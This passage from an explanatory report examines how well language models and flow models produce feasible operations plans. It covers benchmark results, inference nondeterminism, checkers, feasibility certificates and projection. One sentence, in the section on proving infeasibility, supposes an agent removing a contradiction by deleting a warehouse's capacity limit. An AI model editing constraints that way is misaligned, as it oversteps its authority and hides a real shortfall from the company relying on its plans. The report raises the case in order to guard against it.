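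Not all of these errors would make a plan unusable. One of the eight aspects is variety, and a traveller can tolerate two similar restaurants more easily than a missed train. A language model also converted the itineraries into a standard format before the program checked them, and the conversion may have introduced errors. So the 35% probably understates how many itineraries a traveller could follow.

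### Newer models

Some of these scores have risen fast, which is the strongest evidence against a lasting weakness. On the same travel problems, OpenAI's o3 produced fully correct itineraries 11.3% of the time, GPT-5 18.9% and GPT-5.2 35.0%. In SCHEDBench, the feasibility rate rose from 3.7% with GPT-5.4 to 55.9% with GPT-5.5, and the versions tested are dated only seven weeks apart.

The second jump may overstate the progress. Sharma and Sharma used each model's default settings, and providers can change how much a model reasons by default. If GPT-5.5 reasoned more than GPT-5.4, part of the gain comes from the setting. Comparing the two models at equal reasoning budgets would show how much.

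Newer models also don't do better on every test. In ConstraintBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower feasibility rate than Claude Opus 4.5 (49.0% against 50.5%), although more of its plans were optimal. Opus 4.6 returned no usable answer to 13 problems, probably because it often used all its allowed output on reasoning. Without those problems, its rate is about 52%, so the two models are roughly equal. On the hardest nurse rosters in SCHEDBench, GPT-5.5 solved none of 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model overall, solved three.

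Even in job-shop scheduling, five of GPT-5.5's 262 schedules were infeasible, all for problems in the easy group. That rate, about one in 50, is remarkably low for a model without tools, but it is still about 19 times the violation rate of one in 1,000 in the earlier example. The version of GPT-5.5 tested dates from April 2026 and is the newest model in the three benchmarks, so the scores don't cover later models.

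### Lower costs and unstable orders

The Beer Game results are more favourable. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) adds detail to the group's earlier article and reports a better top result. Dai and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence of rapid progress under controlled conditions.

Four copies of a language model played the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory for 25 simulated weeks. Each week, every agent decided how much to order from the next stage, and paid for leftover stock and unfilled orders. The comparison group was more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in 12 groups under the same conditions. Long and colleagues support the comparison with students by citing earlier research in which students and experienced managers achieved similar results in this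 game.

Older models had roughly twice the students' costs. Without any special setup, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. The best setup used Qwen-3 4B with better prompts, shared demand data and a spending limit for each agent, and its costs were 80% lower. The spending limit alone reduced GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% and Llama 4 Maverick's by 41%, because it stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock.

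The averages hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues repeated each game 30 times with identical demand and instructions:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

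The reported savings imply that the students' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's average cost was lower, but its worst run cost more than a typical student game.

Long and colleagues call this problem the agent bullwhip, after the bullwhip effect, the established name for the growing swings in orders that human players produce. They measure it by comparing the same week across repeated games:

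Ψ = (variance of one stage's order across runs) / (variance of the order from the stage below it)

If Ψ is above 1, the differences between runs grow from one stage to the next. In the experiments, the retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, while the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely. The differences also grew from week to week. A small change in an early order alters the stock that every later decision depends on.

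Some of the variation in orders could come from changes in customer demand. The law of total variance separates the two sources:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

Here q is an order and D is the demand over the whole game. The first term is the variation that comes from demand, and the second is the variation that remains when demand is fixed. Long and colleagues set demand to four units every week, which makes the first term zero. The orders still varied widely, so the variation came from the agents. Having each agent generate 10 or even 100 answers and use the most common one didn't solve the problem.

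Extra training worked much better. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games and added up the costs that followed each order. They scored each order by how far these costs were above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and adjusted the model to make orders with lower costs more likely. This reduced the average cost and the variation, as the last row of the table shows. They trained the model on random demand and tested it on the game's standard pattern, in which demand rises once from four units to eight. This is some evidence that the model learned more than one demand pattern, but the rules of the game were the same in training and testing.

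Other studies of the game are less encouraging. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language-model agents ordered short-sightedly and produced the bullwhip effect much as people do, although their decisions were more stable. In *EnterpriseBench* (September 2026), Yang, Pan and colleagues let an agent run only the retailer while the other three stages followed fixed rules. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the total cost ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 depending on how they organised the agent's reasoning. A discussion between several copies of the model gave the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest of nine methods with GPT-4.1. A good result with one model may therefore not carry over to another.

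The game has few hard constraints, but Long and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi-4 and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 broke its basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases.

### Retries, checkers and human planners

ConstraintBench tests how well models solve problems without a solver, which few companies would ask them to do. Tso and colleagues acknowledge this and say that having a model formulate the problem for a solver is more reliable for most applications. Their results matter most when no solver is available or a decision has to be very fast.

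A company could also check each plan and ask for another if it fails. If every attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, three attempts would produce a feasible plan about 96% of the time. With GPT-5.2-pro's separate rates for the ten areas, the same calculation gives only about 80%, because more attempts hardly help in project planning and don't help at all in crew assignment. Both calculations assume that repeated attempts can produce different answers. At the settings Tso and colleagues used, repeating 20 of the problems produced identical answers, so a company would have to change the settings or tell the model what went wrong.

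Retries need a separate checker, because what a model reports about its plan can be wrong. In ConstraintBench, each model had to state the cost or profit of its plan, and each got that figure wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro returned a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. The agents in DeepPlanning could look up facts, but they got no feedback on whether their itinerary was valid before they submitted it.

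Every problem in ConstraintBench has a feasible solution, because Tso and colleagues kept only those that Gurobi could solve. Real planning problems sometimes have no feasible solution, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often models correctly report this.

None of the three benchmarks compares the models with people who attempted the same problems, so a company can't use the scores to judge whether a model would break more constraints than its current planners do. To find out, the company would have to run the same checker on the model's plans and its planners' plans.

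## Would removing the randomness help?

Removing as much randomness as possible from a generative model's sampling makes infeasible plans easier to reproduce and trace, but it doesn't by itself make them rarer. It can also make the model fail every time on a problem it would otherwise solve on some attempts.

### The case for a deterministic path

Dai and colleagues base their case on the flow equation, dX/dt = v(X, t), which moves a random starting point along a fixed path. Many starting points together form a distribution, and its density ρ follows the continuity equation:

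∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0

The term ∇·(ρv) is the net rate at which probability leaves a small region. Like the stock in a warehouse, the probability in the region changes only through what enters and what leaves. If v = 1 everywhere on a line, the distribution slides to the right at a constant speed and keeps its shape.

An auditor can replay the path to a faulty plan, and can also run the equation backwards to find the plan's starting point and check how unusual it was. Suppose the starting points follow a three-dimensional standard Gaussian distribution. Only about 0.11% of them lie 4 or more units from the centre, so a faulty plan that began there came from a rare draw. If it began 1.5 units from the centre, the draw was ordinary, and other ordinary draws may well fail too. The replay doesn't explain the fault, though, because v is still a neural network.

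Other models offer much of this too. An operator can replay a random sampler by recording its seed, the number that determines its random draws. A seed doesn't let an auditor work backwards from a finished plan, but diffusion models also have a deterministic form that does. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) describes flow and diffusion models as closely related ways to turn one distribution into another. Xie also co-wrote *Assured Autonomy*.

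### Why both samplers break constraints equally often

Dai and colleagues write that randomness in operations leads to inconsistent outputs, intermittent violations and failures that are hard to diagnose. Randomness does make outputs inconsistent, but under ideal conditions it doesn't affect how often they violate a constraint.

The derivation is short. Start with a deterministic sampler that has velocity v and density ρ. At every moment, add noise of strength g, together with a pull along the score, ∇ log ρ, towards regions of higher density:

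dX = [v + (g²/2) ∇ log ρ] dt + g dW

Here dW is a small Gaussian step. The density p of this noisy sampler follows the Fokker–Planck equation, the counterpart of the continuity equation for random motion:

∂p/∂t = −∇·(pv) − (g²/2) ∇·(p ∇ log ρ) + (g²/2) ∇·∇p

Substituting p = ρ makes the last two terms cancel, because ρ ∇ log ρ = ∇ρ, and leaves the continuity equation. If both samplers start from the same distribution, they have the same density at every later time, whatever the value of g. In a diffusion model, g = 0 gives the deterministic probability-flow equation, and a positive g gives a stochastic sampler. Cheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by rewriting the Fokker–Planck equation as a continuity equation.

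The violation rate depends only on the final density. With F for the feasible set and T for the end time, it is

violation rate = 1 − ∫_F ρ(x, T) dx

Suppose the quantity for warehouse 1 has a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 1. Both samplers then exceed the capacity of 50 in about 2.3% of draws. In the deterministic sampler, the same 2.3% of starting points always lead to a violation, while any starting point might lead to one in the stochastic sampler.

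The derivation assumes an exact score and infinitely small steps, which real models don't have. With a learned score the two terms no longer cancel, and the noisy sampler can do better or worse. Suppose, for example, that the distribution has already reached its final form, so v = 0, and the sampler keeps adding noise and following the learned score. The violation rate then falls towards 0.6% if that score corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, and rises towards 4.8% if it corresponds to 1.2. Developers therefore have to measure which sampler does better with their model. In Drozdova's Sudoku experiments, the share of valid grids depended on the sampler.

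### Infeasible plans from a deterministic flow

A smooth flow that starts from a Gaussian gives every infeasible region some probability, so it can't rule out infeasible plans either. A developer has to restrict the flow's outputs to the feasible set, and determinism alone doesn't do that.

A company could remove the last of the randomness by always starting from the same point, such as the centre of the Gaussian, but the centre can be the worst place to start. In the example where the entire load must go to either depot −1 or depot +1, suppose half the training plans use each depot. By symmetry, the exact velocity at zero is zero at every noise level, so a point that starts at zero stays there. Every run then returns the same invalid plan, halfway between the depots, although almost any other starting point would have given a valid one.

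### What the revised paper changed

Dai and colleagues qualified their claim in the May 2026 revision of their paper. They now say that determinism alone guarantees neither safety nor certifiability, and they describe the claim as architectural. On this reading, deterministic transport gives engineers convenient places to attach constraints, monitors and records. They also say that reproducible decoding in a language model doesn't enforce feasibility.

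The December 2025 version lacks these statements. Its table of autonomy levels pairs fully autonomous operations with "deterministic flow-based AI"; the revision changes this to "constraint-aware, auditable generative AI". Its section on power grids calls for a decision regime that is deterministic, certifiable and constraint-preserving, but does not distinguish what each property contributes.

The first version already presented flow models only as a design pattern and warned that a model can accept constraints and still be unsafe. The derivation above is consistent with the revised claim. It counts against inferring from the first version that deterministic generation would reduce violations.

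### Language models without sampling

An operator can make a language model nominally deterministic with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Sharma and Sharma used it in their scheduling benchmark, and even the best model produced infeasible schedules for 44% of the problems. Greedy decoding therefore isn't enough to ensure feasibility. We can't tell from their results whether it helped or hurt, because they didn't also run the models with sampling.

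Removing the randomness through greedy decoding could help or hurt. Suppose a model gives the infeasible plan (55, 40, 5) a probability of 40%, and gives the feasible plans (50, 40, 10), (49, 40, 11) and (48, 40, 12) 20% each. Greedy decoding starts with "55", the most likely first number, and returns the infeasible plan every time. Sampling returns a feasible plan in 60% of attempts, so a company that checks each plan and allows three independent attempts gets a feasible plan about 94% of the time. If instead the 40% plan were feasible and the other three weren't, greedy decoding would always succeed and each sample would fail 60% of the time.

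Greedy decoding also fixes the answer only for one exact prompt. One of Sharma and Sharma's smallest factory problems has six jobs, which a planner can list in 720 orders. Each order is a separate prompt and could produce a different schedule. In their shuffling test, the number of violations per scheduled item changed by 0.116 in the median case for Llama 4 Maverick and by 0.041 for GPT-5.4. Different shuffles of the same problem differed by 0.075 and 0.025, respectively. Much of this instability therefore comes from the order in which a planner writes things down.

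### Different answers to the same prompt

Sharma and Sharma ran each model once on each problem through the providers' servers, assuming that greedy decoding makes repeated runs identical. That assumption is often wrong, because servers can return different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that turns sampling off.

Part of the cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum can differ in its last binary digits depending on the order. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of addition in the programs on the server's chips varies with the size of the batch, so the same request can get slightly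 different token scores on different occasions. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text can then diverge, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

Willison (2025) quotes on his blog an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing server load as the main reason for the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a computation can be deterministic for a given batch while its result still depends on which batch a request joins.

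In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared small models' top-ranked next tokens at 32,640 positions when the models processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of positions where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran each text alone a second time, nothing changed.

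The rate depends on the number format. The top token changed at 320 positions (0.98%) with bfloat16, a common lower-precision format, and never with full 32-bit numbers. At 0.98% per token, an 80-token answer has about a 55% chance of containing at least one change, if the changes are independent. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty didn't measure feasibility, and many of these changes may only have swapped one harmless word for another, but in a plan a single changed token can turn 50 into 55.

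Repeatability tests can also mislead. In one model, batching changed about 55% of the score gaps when the text was 256 tokens long and none when it was 512 tokens long. A company that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that it had no problem. Tso and colleagues saw identical repeats on 20 problems, but this is weak evidence of repeatability because the answers might have differed at another text length or server load.

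Providers can fix the variation, at a price:

| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers in the same order for every batch size | Removes the effect of batching | About half the speed |
| Use 32-bit numbers | No changes at 32,640 positions | About twice the memory and computation |
| Recompute tokens at risk of changing | Restores repeatable answers | 8–18.6% of tokens need a second calculation |
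| Train the model to separate its two leading scores | Cuts changes by 35%, but 38.1% of answers still differ | 1.3–2.9 percentage points of accuracy |

According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the first remedy has begun to appear in the software that runs models on servers. The paper also cites evidence that the type and number of chips can change a model's answers under greedy decoding. An investigator who tries to reproduce a fault on newer hardware may therefore get a different plan.

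The same caution applies to flow models, because their velocity fields are neural networks that run on the same kinds of chips. A smooth flow usually keeps a tiny rounding difference small, but a point near the boundary between two depots could end at either one. Replaying a run exactly therefore requires recording the hardware, software, number format and batch size as well as the starting point.

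### The value of repeatable and varied outputs

Repeatability makes testing much easier. To show with 95% confidence that a stochastic model breaks a constraint in at most one run out of 1,000 on a particular problem, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. With a fully deterministic system, one run shows whether that exact input produces a violation. Developers can also save a set of problems with their answers and rerun them after every update, which software engineers call regression testing. If an answer changes, they know the update caused it.

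Variation makes retries worthwhile and is essential when a model generates scenarios instead of plans. Cheng and colleagues use the newsvendor problem, in which a company orders stock before it knows the demand. If each unsold unit costs h and each missing unit costs b, the best order is the quantity that covers demand with probability b/(b + h). With h = 1, b = 9 and Gaussian demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the company should order about 126 units. If a model returned only the most likely demand, 100, and the company ordered that amount, it would run short about half the time.

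Dai and colleagues' design keeps this kind of variation, since a flow model draws a new starting point for each scenario. A company can do much the same with other generators if it fixes the numerical settings and records the seed of every draw. It can then reproduce any plan that causes trouble and still generate another when the checker rejects the first.

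## What counts as verified feasibility?

To verify that a plan is feasible, a company needs a specification of the constraints, a sound checker that tests the plan against that specification, and trustworthy input data. It also needs a rule for what to do when no feasible plan exists. These requirements are the same whether the plan comes from a language model, a flow model or a planner using a spreadsheet.

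### The four parts

The specification states the constraints in a form a program can evaluate. In the allocation example, it consists of the required total, the three capacities and the whole-number rule.

A checker is sound if it accepts only feasible plans:

checker accepts x ⟹ x ∈ F

where F is the feasible set. It is complete if it also accepts every feasible plan. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a company wants both properties. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound checker can send five units to a full warehouse, while an incomplete one only wastes a good plan.

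The ConstraintBench checker by Tso and colleagues looks for unknown names, negative quantities and missing fields before it tests the constraints. It treats an answer it can't read as infeasible. Without that rule, a malformed plan could pass because the checker found nothing to test.

Rounding can make a checker unsound. Solvers usually accept small deviations, for example by treating any number within 0.00001 of zero as zero. Suppose y is 1 if a warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and the specification lets the warehouse receive at most 100,000 × y units. A solver can then set y to 0.00001, report the warehouse as closed and still send it one unit. A checker avoids this error by rounding y to 0 before testing the limit in exact arithmetic.

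The checker also needs the right numbers. If warehouse 1 can hold 50 units and already has five, it has room for 45 more, and a checker that still uses 50 will accept a plan that doesn't fit. These numbers should reach the checker without passing through the model. Otherwise, if the model copies a price wrongly, as one did in DeepPlanning, the checker will use the wrong price too.

The rule for infeasible problems has to cover both a proof that no feasible plan exists and a model's failure to find one before time runs out. Rejecting 1,000 proposals doesn't prove that the problem is infeasible. A company might hold back part of the order if infeasibility has been proved, and fall back on a simpler, previously checked plan if the model runs out of time.

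### Five guarantees

People use "feasible" for guarantees of very different strength. In the table below, x is the plan, and u contains the quantities that nobody knows exactly in advance, such as demand or the size of a unit. The inequality g(x, u) ≤ 0 stands for all the constraints together.

| Guarantee | Formula | In the allocation example |
|---|---|---|
| This plan satisfies the constraints | g(x, u₀) ≤ 0 for the recorded data u₀ | (50, 40, 10) fits the capacities on record |
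| Every output of the generator G does | g(G(z), u₀) ≤ 0 for every random draw z | The model can't produce (55, 40, 5) |
| The plan does so for all values in an uncertainty set U | g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U | The plan fits whatever size the units have, within stated limits |
| The constraints can be met at every later step | A(s) is not empty, and f(s, a, u) ∈ S, for every s in S, a in A(s) and u in U | Tomorrow's delivery will fit too |
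| The constraints hold with probability at least 1 − ε | P(g(x, u) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε | With ε = 0.01, the plan fits at least 99 times out of 100 |

In the fourth row, S is a set of safe states, A(s) contains the actions allowed in state s, and f gives the next state. The property in this row, recursive feasibility, depends on how an operation develops over time, so checking today's plan alone can't establish it.

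A checker that tests each plan provides the first guarantee. It also provides something close to the second, because a system that releases only accepted plans never releases an infeasible one, even if its generator often produces them. However, such a system sometimes releases no plan at all.

The third guarantee protects against uncertain data. Suppose each unit takes up between 0.9 and 1.1 units of space instead of exactly 1. In the worst case, 50 units need 55 units of space, so the cheapest plan no longer qualifies. Nobody has to test every combination of sizes, since the units need the most space when all of them have the largest size. The robust constraint for warehouse 1 is therefore

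1.1 × x₁ ≤ 50, which gives x₁ ≤ 45.45

and the company can send at most 45 whole units. The limits for the other two warehouses fall from 40 to 36 and from 30 to 27. The cheapest robust plan is (45, 36, 19), which costs 174, about 9% more than before.

A chance constraint, the fifth guarantee, may allow more units than the robust limit of 45. If the sizes are independent and spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, 49 units have only about a 0.7% chance of overfilling warehouse 1, because large and small units tend to cancel out. A company that accepts a 1% risk there could send 49. But if all the units come from one production run and have the same size, the chance rises to about 40%, and a 1% risk allows only 45.

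The chance constraint depends on the assumed distribution, including how the sizes vary together, while the robust guarantee depends only on the assumed range of sizes. The robust guarantee no longer applies if a batch arrives with units of size 1.2, which is outside that range.

Dai and colleagues apply their chance constraint to generated scenarios rather than to plans. For example, it requires a model's outage or demand scenarios to be physically possible with at least a stated probability. A model can meet that condition even if a plan based on its scenarios overfills a warehouse.

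### Finding a plan and checking one

Checking a proposed plan takes one pass through the constraints, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the specification. Finding a feasible plan can be much harder. With 300 yes-or-no assignments, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible rosters, and no known method finds a feasible one quickly in every case. Solvers often succeed by ruling out large groups of plans at once, and some problems, including the allocation example, are easy.

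McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that a program for a complex task should return a certificate with each answer, meaning evidence that a simple checker can use to confirm it. Proving that a large program always works is difficult, but showing that one answer is correct is often easy. A user who can check the certificate doesn't have to trust the program or even understand it. For a claim that a feasible plan exists, the plan itself is the certificate.

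The checker still needs to be trustworthy, but it can be small. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) puts modern solvers at several hundred thousand lines of code. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker with 3,893 lines that tests whether an AI agent's rewritten version of an optimisation problem has the same best value as the original.

Bai and colleagues prove that their checker is sound, assuming its code follows its stated rules. The checker also rejected all 12,544 deliberately faulty certificates they gave it. This is good evidence that the code is correct, though nobody has formally verified it.

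Checking takes more computation as the guarantee becomes stronger. A grid operator who wants a plan to survive the loss of any one of 1,000 power lines has 1,000 cases to test. The number rises to 499,500 if the plan must survive the loss of any two lines.

### Proving that no plan exists

A claim that no feasible plan exists doesn't come with a plan to check. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes the same problem in claims that a result is the best possible. Anyone can test the result, but they often have to trust the solver that nothing better exists.

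Sometimes the proof is short. Suppose the company has to place 130 units instead of 100. Adding the three capacity limits gives

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 50 + 40 + 30 = 120

but the total has to be 130. No plan can satisfy both conditions, and anyone can confirm this with one addition. The same sum shows that the company must hold back at least 10 units.

For linear constraints, a proof of this kind always exists when the problem is infeasible, as long as the quantities may be fractions. Write the constraints as Ax ≤ b, with one row for each. Farkas's lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

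- some x satisfies Ax ≤ b;
- some list of multipliers y ≥ 0 satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The multipliers, known as a Farkas certificate, give the weight of each constraint in the sum. Adding the weighted constraints cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ yᵀb, which is impossible because yᵀb is negative. In the example, the total of 130 becomes two inequalities, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 130 and −x₁ − x₂ − x₃ ≤ −130. A weight of 1 for each capacity and for the second inequality, and 0 for everything else, gives

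0 ≤ 50 + 40 + 30 − 130 = −10

A Farkas certificate contains only one number per constraint. McConnell and colleagues point out that a user has to understand why a certificate proves the claim, but not why one always exists, so the person checking a Farkas certificate doesn't need to know why Farkas' lemma is true.

The same method can prove that a plan is the cheapest. In the original problem with 100 units,

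x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 3(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 300 − 100 − 40 = 160

so no feasible plan costs less than 160.

Whole-number constraints make such proofs harder. Suppose the company in the earlier example must place 109 units, each of which may take up as much as 1.1 units of space. If it could split units, the warehouses would hold 120/1.1, or about 109.09, so a plan would exist, which rules out a Farkas certificate. But the warehouses can hold only 45, 36 and 27 whole units, or 108 in total, so no plan exists. Proving this requires rounding each warehouse's limit down before adding.

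Other problems also require a division into cases. Cheung and colleagues give this example:

2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2, −x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 3

The fractions x₁ = 10/17 and x₂ = −1/17 satisfy all three constraints, but no integers do. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, the first constraint fails. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1, the third fails. If x₁ ≥ 1, the second constraint requires x₂ ≥ 1/4, and therefore x₂ ≥ 1. But adding the second constraint to three times the third gives 14x₂ ≤ 11, which contradicts x₂ ≥ 1.

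Three cases are enough here, but each level of splits can double the number, so 30 levels can produce about a billion. No known form of certificate is short for every infeasible integer problem. If one existed, the problem classes NP and co-NP would be the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

Some integer problems still have short certificates. One example in *Certifying Algorithms* amounts to dividing jobs between two machines so that no two conflicting jobs share a machine. If job A conflicts with B, B with C, and C with A, no division works. Any ring of conflicts with an odd number of jobs also proves that no division works.

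Certificates for harder problems are often manageable too. For 39 of the easier problems in their tests, Cheung and colleagues needed an average of 48 seconds to solve a problem and write its certificate, and 11.5 seconds to check it. A single certificate for the mathematical conjecture in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) would exceed a terabyte. The researchers instead divided the problem into 38 parts, checked the parts' certificates in a total of 33 minutes of computing time, and confirmed that the parts covered the whole problem.

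Checking a certificate can take longer than solving the problem. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), the median checking time was almost six times the solving time. Certificates are still useful, because the same tests exposed nine occasions, on four problems, when Gurobi wrongly reported finding the best solution, and four wrong results from an exact version of SCIP, an academic solver. Tso and colleagues relied on Gurobi for the best value of each problem, so their optimality scores could be wrong for the same reason, but their feasibility scores avoid this risk because the checker tested each plan directly.

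When a problem is infeasible, a solver such as Gurobi can extract a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold. In the 130-unit example, this set contains the total and the three capacities, and removing any one makes the rest satisfiable. Dai and colleagues describe infeasibility as a signal to escalate, and cite work in which an agent uses such sets to repair a faulty problem statement. But an agent allowed to edit constraints could also remove the contradiction by deleting warehouse 3's capacity limit, which wouldn't create any space. The company's rule should therefore state who may relax which constraints.

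### The specification gap

A proof of feasibility covers only the written constraints and the recorded data. Suppose warehouse 2 has no licence for flammable goods, the units are flammable, and nobody included this restriction in the specification. The checker would correctly accept (50, 40, 10), but the delivery would be illegal.

Pandey made a similar mistake in a project to find small circuits for ciphers. The program built one cipher's matrices in the wrong pattern, and the project's checks missed the error because they compared each circuit only with the matrix in the specification. The error came to light because the program's circuit used 134 logic gates, while a published result used 121. With the right matrix, the program also reached 121.

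The problem a solver works on can also differ from the one the user stated. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), SCIP can write a certificate of its reasoning, and a formally verified checker is available. But the certificate covers the problem only after presolving, the stage in which the solver simplifies it. If presolving introduces an error, the certificate may be a valid proof about a problem that differs from the user's.

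Bai and colleagues close a gap of this kind by comparing an agent's rewritten problem with the original. Their checker certified rewritten versions of all 240 problems in a standard collection, with a median time of 0.3 seconds. They acknowledge that someone must still confirm separately that the original problem matches the user's plain-language request. That step matters even more if a language model also translates the request into a solver problem.

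A company can narrow the specification gap by running the checker on old plans. If the checker rejects plans that staff carried out without trouble, a constraint is probably too strict. If it accepts plans that staff had to correct, a constraint is probably missing or a number is wrong. This test can't prove that the specification is complete, because the old plans may not include every relevant case, such as flammable goods.

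### A second model as reviewer

Asking a second language model to review a plan takes less work than writing a checker, but the model's approval is weaker evidence. The review is also generated text, so the model can approve an infeasible plan, and its approval includes nothing that a simple program could check.

Suppose 65% of the proposed plans are feasible, as with the best model in ConstraintBench. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the infeasible plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the feasible ones. Then about 10% of the approved plans are infeasible. A second reviewer with the same error rates would reduce this to about 2% if their mistakes were independent. If both reviewers miss the same infeasible plans, the share stays at roughly 10%.

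A model reviewing another model's plan may well make the same mistakes. Tso and colleagues list misunderstood task durations among the systematic failures in ConstraintBench, and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding could have approved the resulting plans.

A reviewer may also lack information. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, divide the risk of a wrong decision into two parts:

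risk = V(H) + e(H)

Here H is the available information, V(H) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with it, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. A reviewer who reads the same reports as the planner can reduce only e(H), because reducing V(H) requires new information.

In their example, a service centre can handle 11 of its 12 appointments and may be able to use an outside provider for the last one. A reviewer can notice the shortage but can't identify a provider whose record nobody has opened. Ao and colleagues also count it as a failure to answer that no plan exists when a feasible one does. They show that a decision is guaranteed to be correct only if it is correct in every situation consistent with the available information. This is like the robust guarantee, with U containing everything the unread records might show. The analysis doesn't provide error rates for actual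 reviewers.

The strongest argument for model review is that it can find problems outside the specification. A model that reads the warehouse contracts might detect that the specification omits the rule on flammable goods, which a checker can't do. Pandey had a language-model agent audit a draft paper by recalculating every number from the raw records. The draft said that four results had failed certification. The audit traced these failures to the project's time limit, and all four results passed without the limit. The agent had rerun proofs saved on disk, so its finding didn't rest on its opinion alone.

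Pandey also describes a clear and confident written argument that was wrong. According to the argument, one cipher used its matrix in a different orientation, so Pandey changed the matrix. A numerical test then failed with the new version and passed with the old one.

A company can get much of the benefit of model review by letting the reviewer raise objections but not grant approval. If the company releases a plan only when the checker accepts it and the reviewer has no objection, the reviewer can't weaken the checker's guarantee. But false alarms would delay some feasible plans, one in 20 at the 5% rate above. When an objection reveals a missing constraint, the staff can add it to the specification, and the checker will test every later plan against it.

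## Can a generator be built to produce only feasible outputs?

Developers can build such a generator when the constraints are simple. If the feasible set is convex, meaning every point on the straight line between two feasible plans is also feasible, a final correction can guarantee that the output satisfies every constraint. A language model's output can also be guaranteed feasible if a program can tell, before each token, which choices can still lead to a complete feasible plan. But whole-number and either/or decisions make the feasible set non-convex, and for a long plan, checking the choices before each token can be as hard as the planning itself.

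### Drawing again until a plan passes

Rejection sampling needs no change to the model. A program draws a plan, checks it, and draws again if it's infeasible. If each draw is feasible with probability p, independently of the others, the program needs 1/p draws on average, and the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a program divided the 100 units in the allocation example at random, rejection sampling would need about 22 draws on average to find a feasible division. In the earlier case of ten full warehouses, where one draw in 1,024 kept within every capacity, it would need an average of 1,024. Zhao and colleagues' plain diffusion model produced no valid tangrams, so rejection sampling might never have returned one.

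An average feasibility rate can hide this problem. Suppose a model's draws are feasible 99% of the time on half of a company's problems and 1% of the time on the other half. Finding a feasible plan would take about 50 draws per problem on average, because the hard problems would take about 100 each, whereas the average feasibility rate of 50% would imply only two. With a limit of 100 draws per problem, about 37% of the hard problems would still have no plan, and these may well fall on the busiest days.

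Rejection sampling preserves the relative probabilities of feasible plans, so if the model gives one feasible plan twice the probability of another, the accepted plans keep that ratio. Faster methods often change the ratio, so researchers use rejection sampling as the reference for what a constrained generator should produce. With a continuous model, rejection sampling still needs a tolerance for equality constraints.

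### Moving a plan to the nearest feasible point

Projection repairs an infeasible proposal y by replacing it with the closest point of the feasible set F:

P(y) = the x in F that minimises ‖x − y‖²

Suppose a model proposes (53, 32, 18). The total is 103, and warehouse 1 is three units over capacity. The nearest feasible plan is (50, 32, 18), which fixes both problems with one change.

Correcting one constraint at a time doesn't always work. Taking one unit from each warehouse gives (52, 31, 17), which has the right total but still overfills warehouse 1. Cutting the first quantity to 50 then leaves a total of 98. A projection has to treat all the constraints together. In this example, a program can compute

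xᵢ = min(cᵢ, max(0, yᵢ − ν))

where cᵢ is the capacity of warehouse i and ν is a common adjustment. It then searches for the ν that makes the total 100. For (53, 32, 18), ν is 0. For the infeasible plan (55, 40, 5), ν is −5 and the result is (50, 40, 10), which happens to be the cheapest plan. The nearest feasible plan usually isn't the cheapest, though: (50, 32, 18) costs 168, which is 8 more than necessary.

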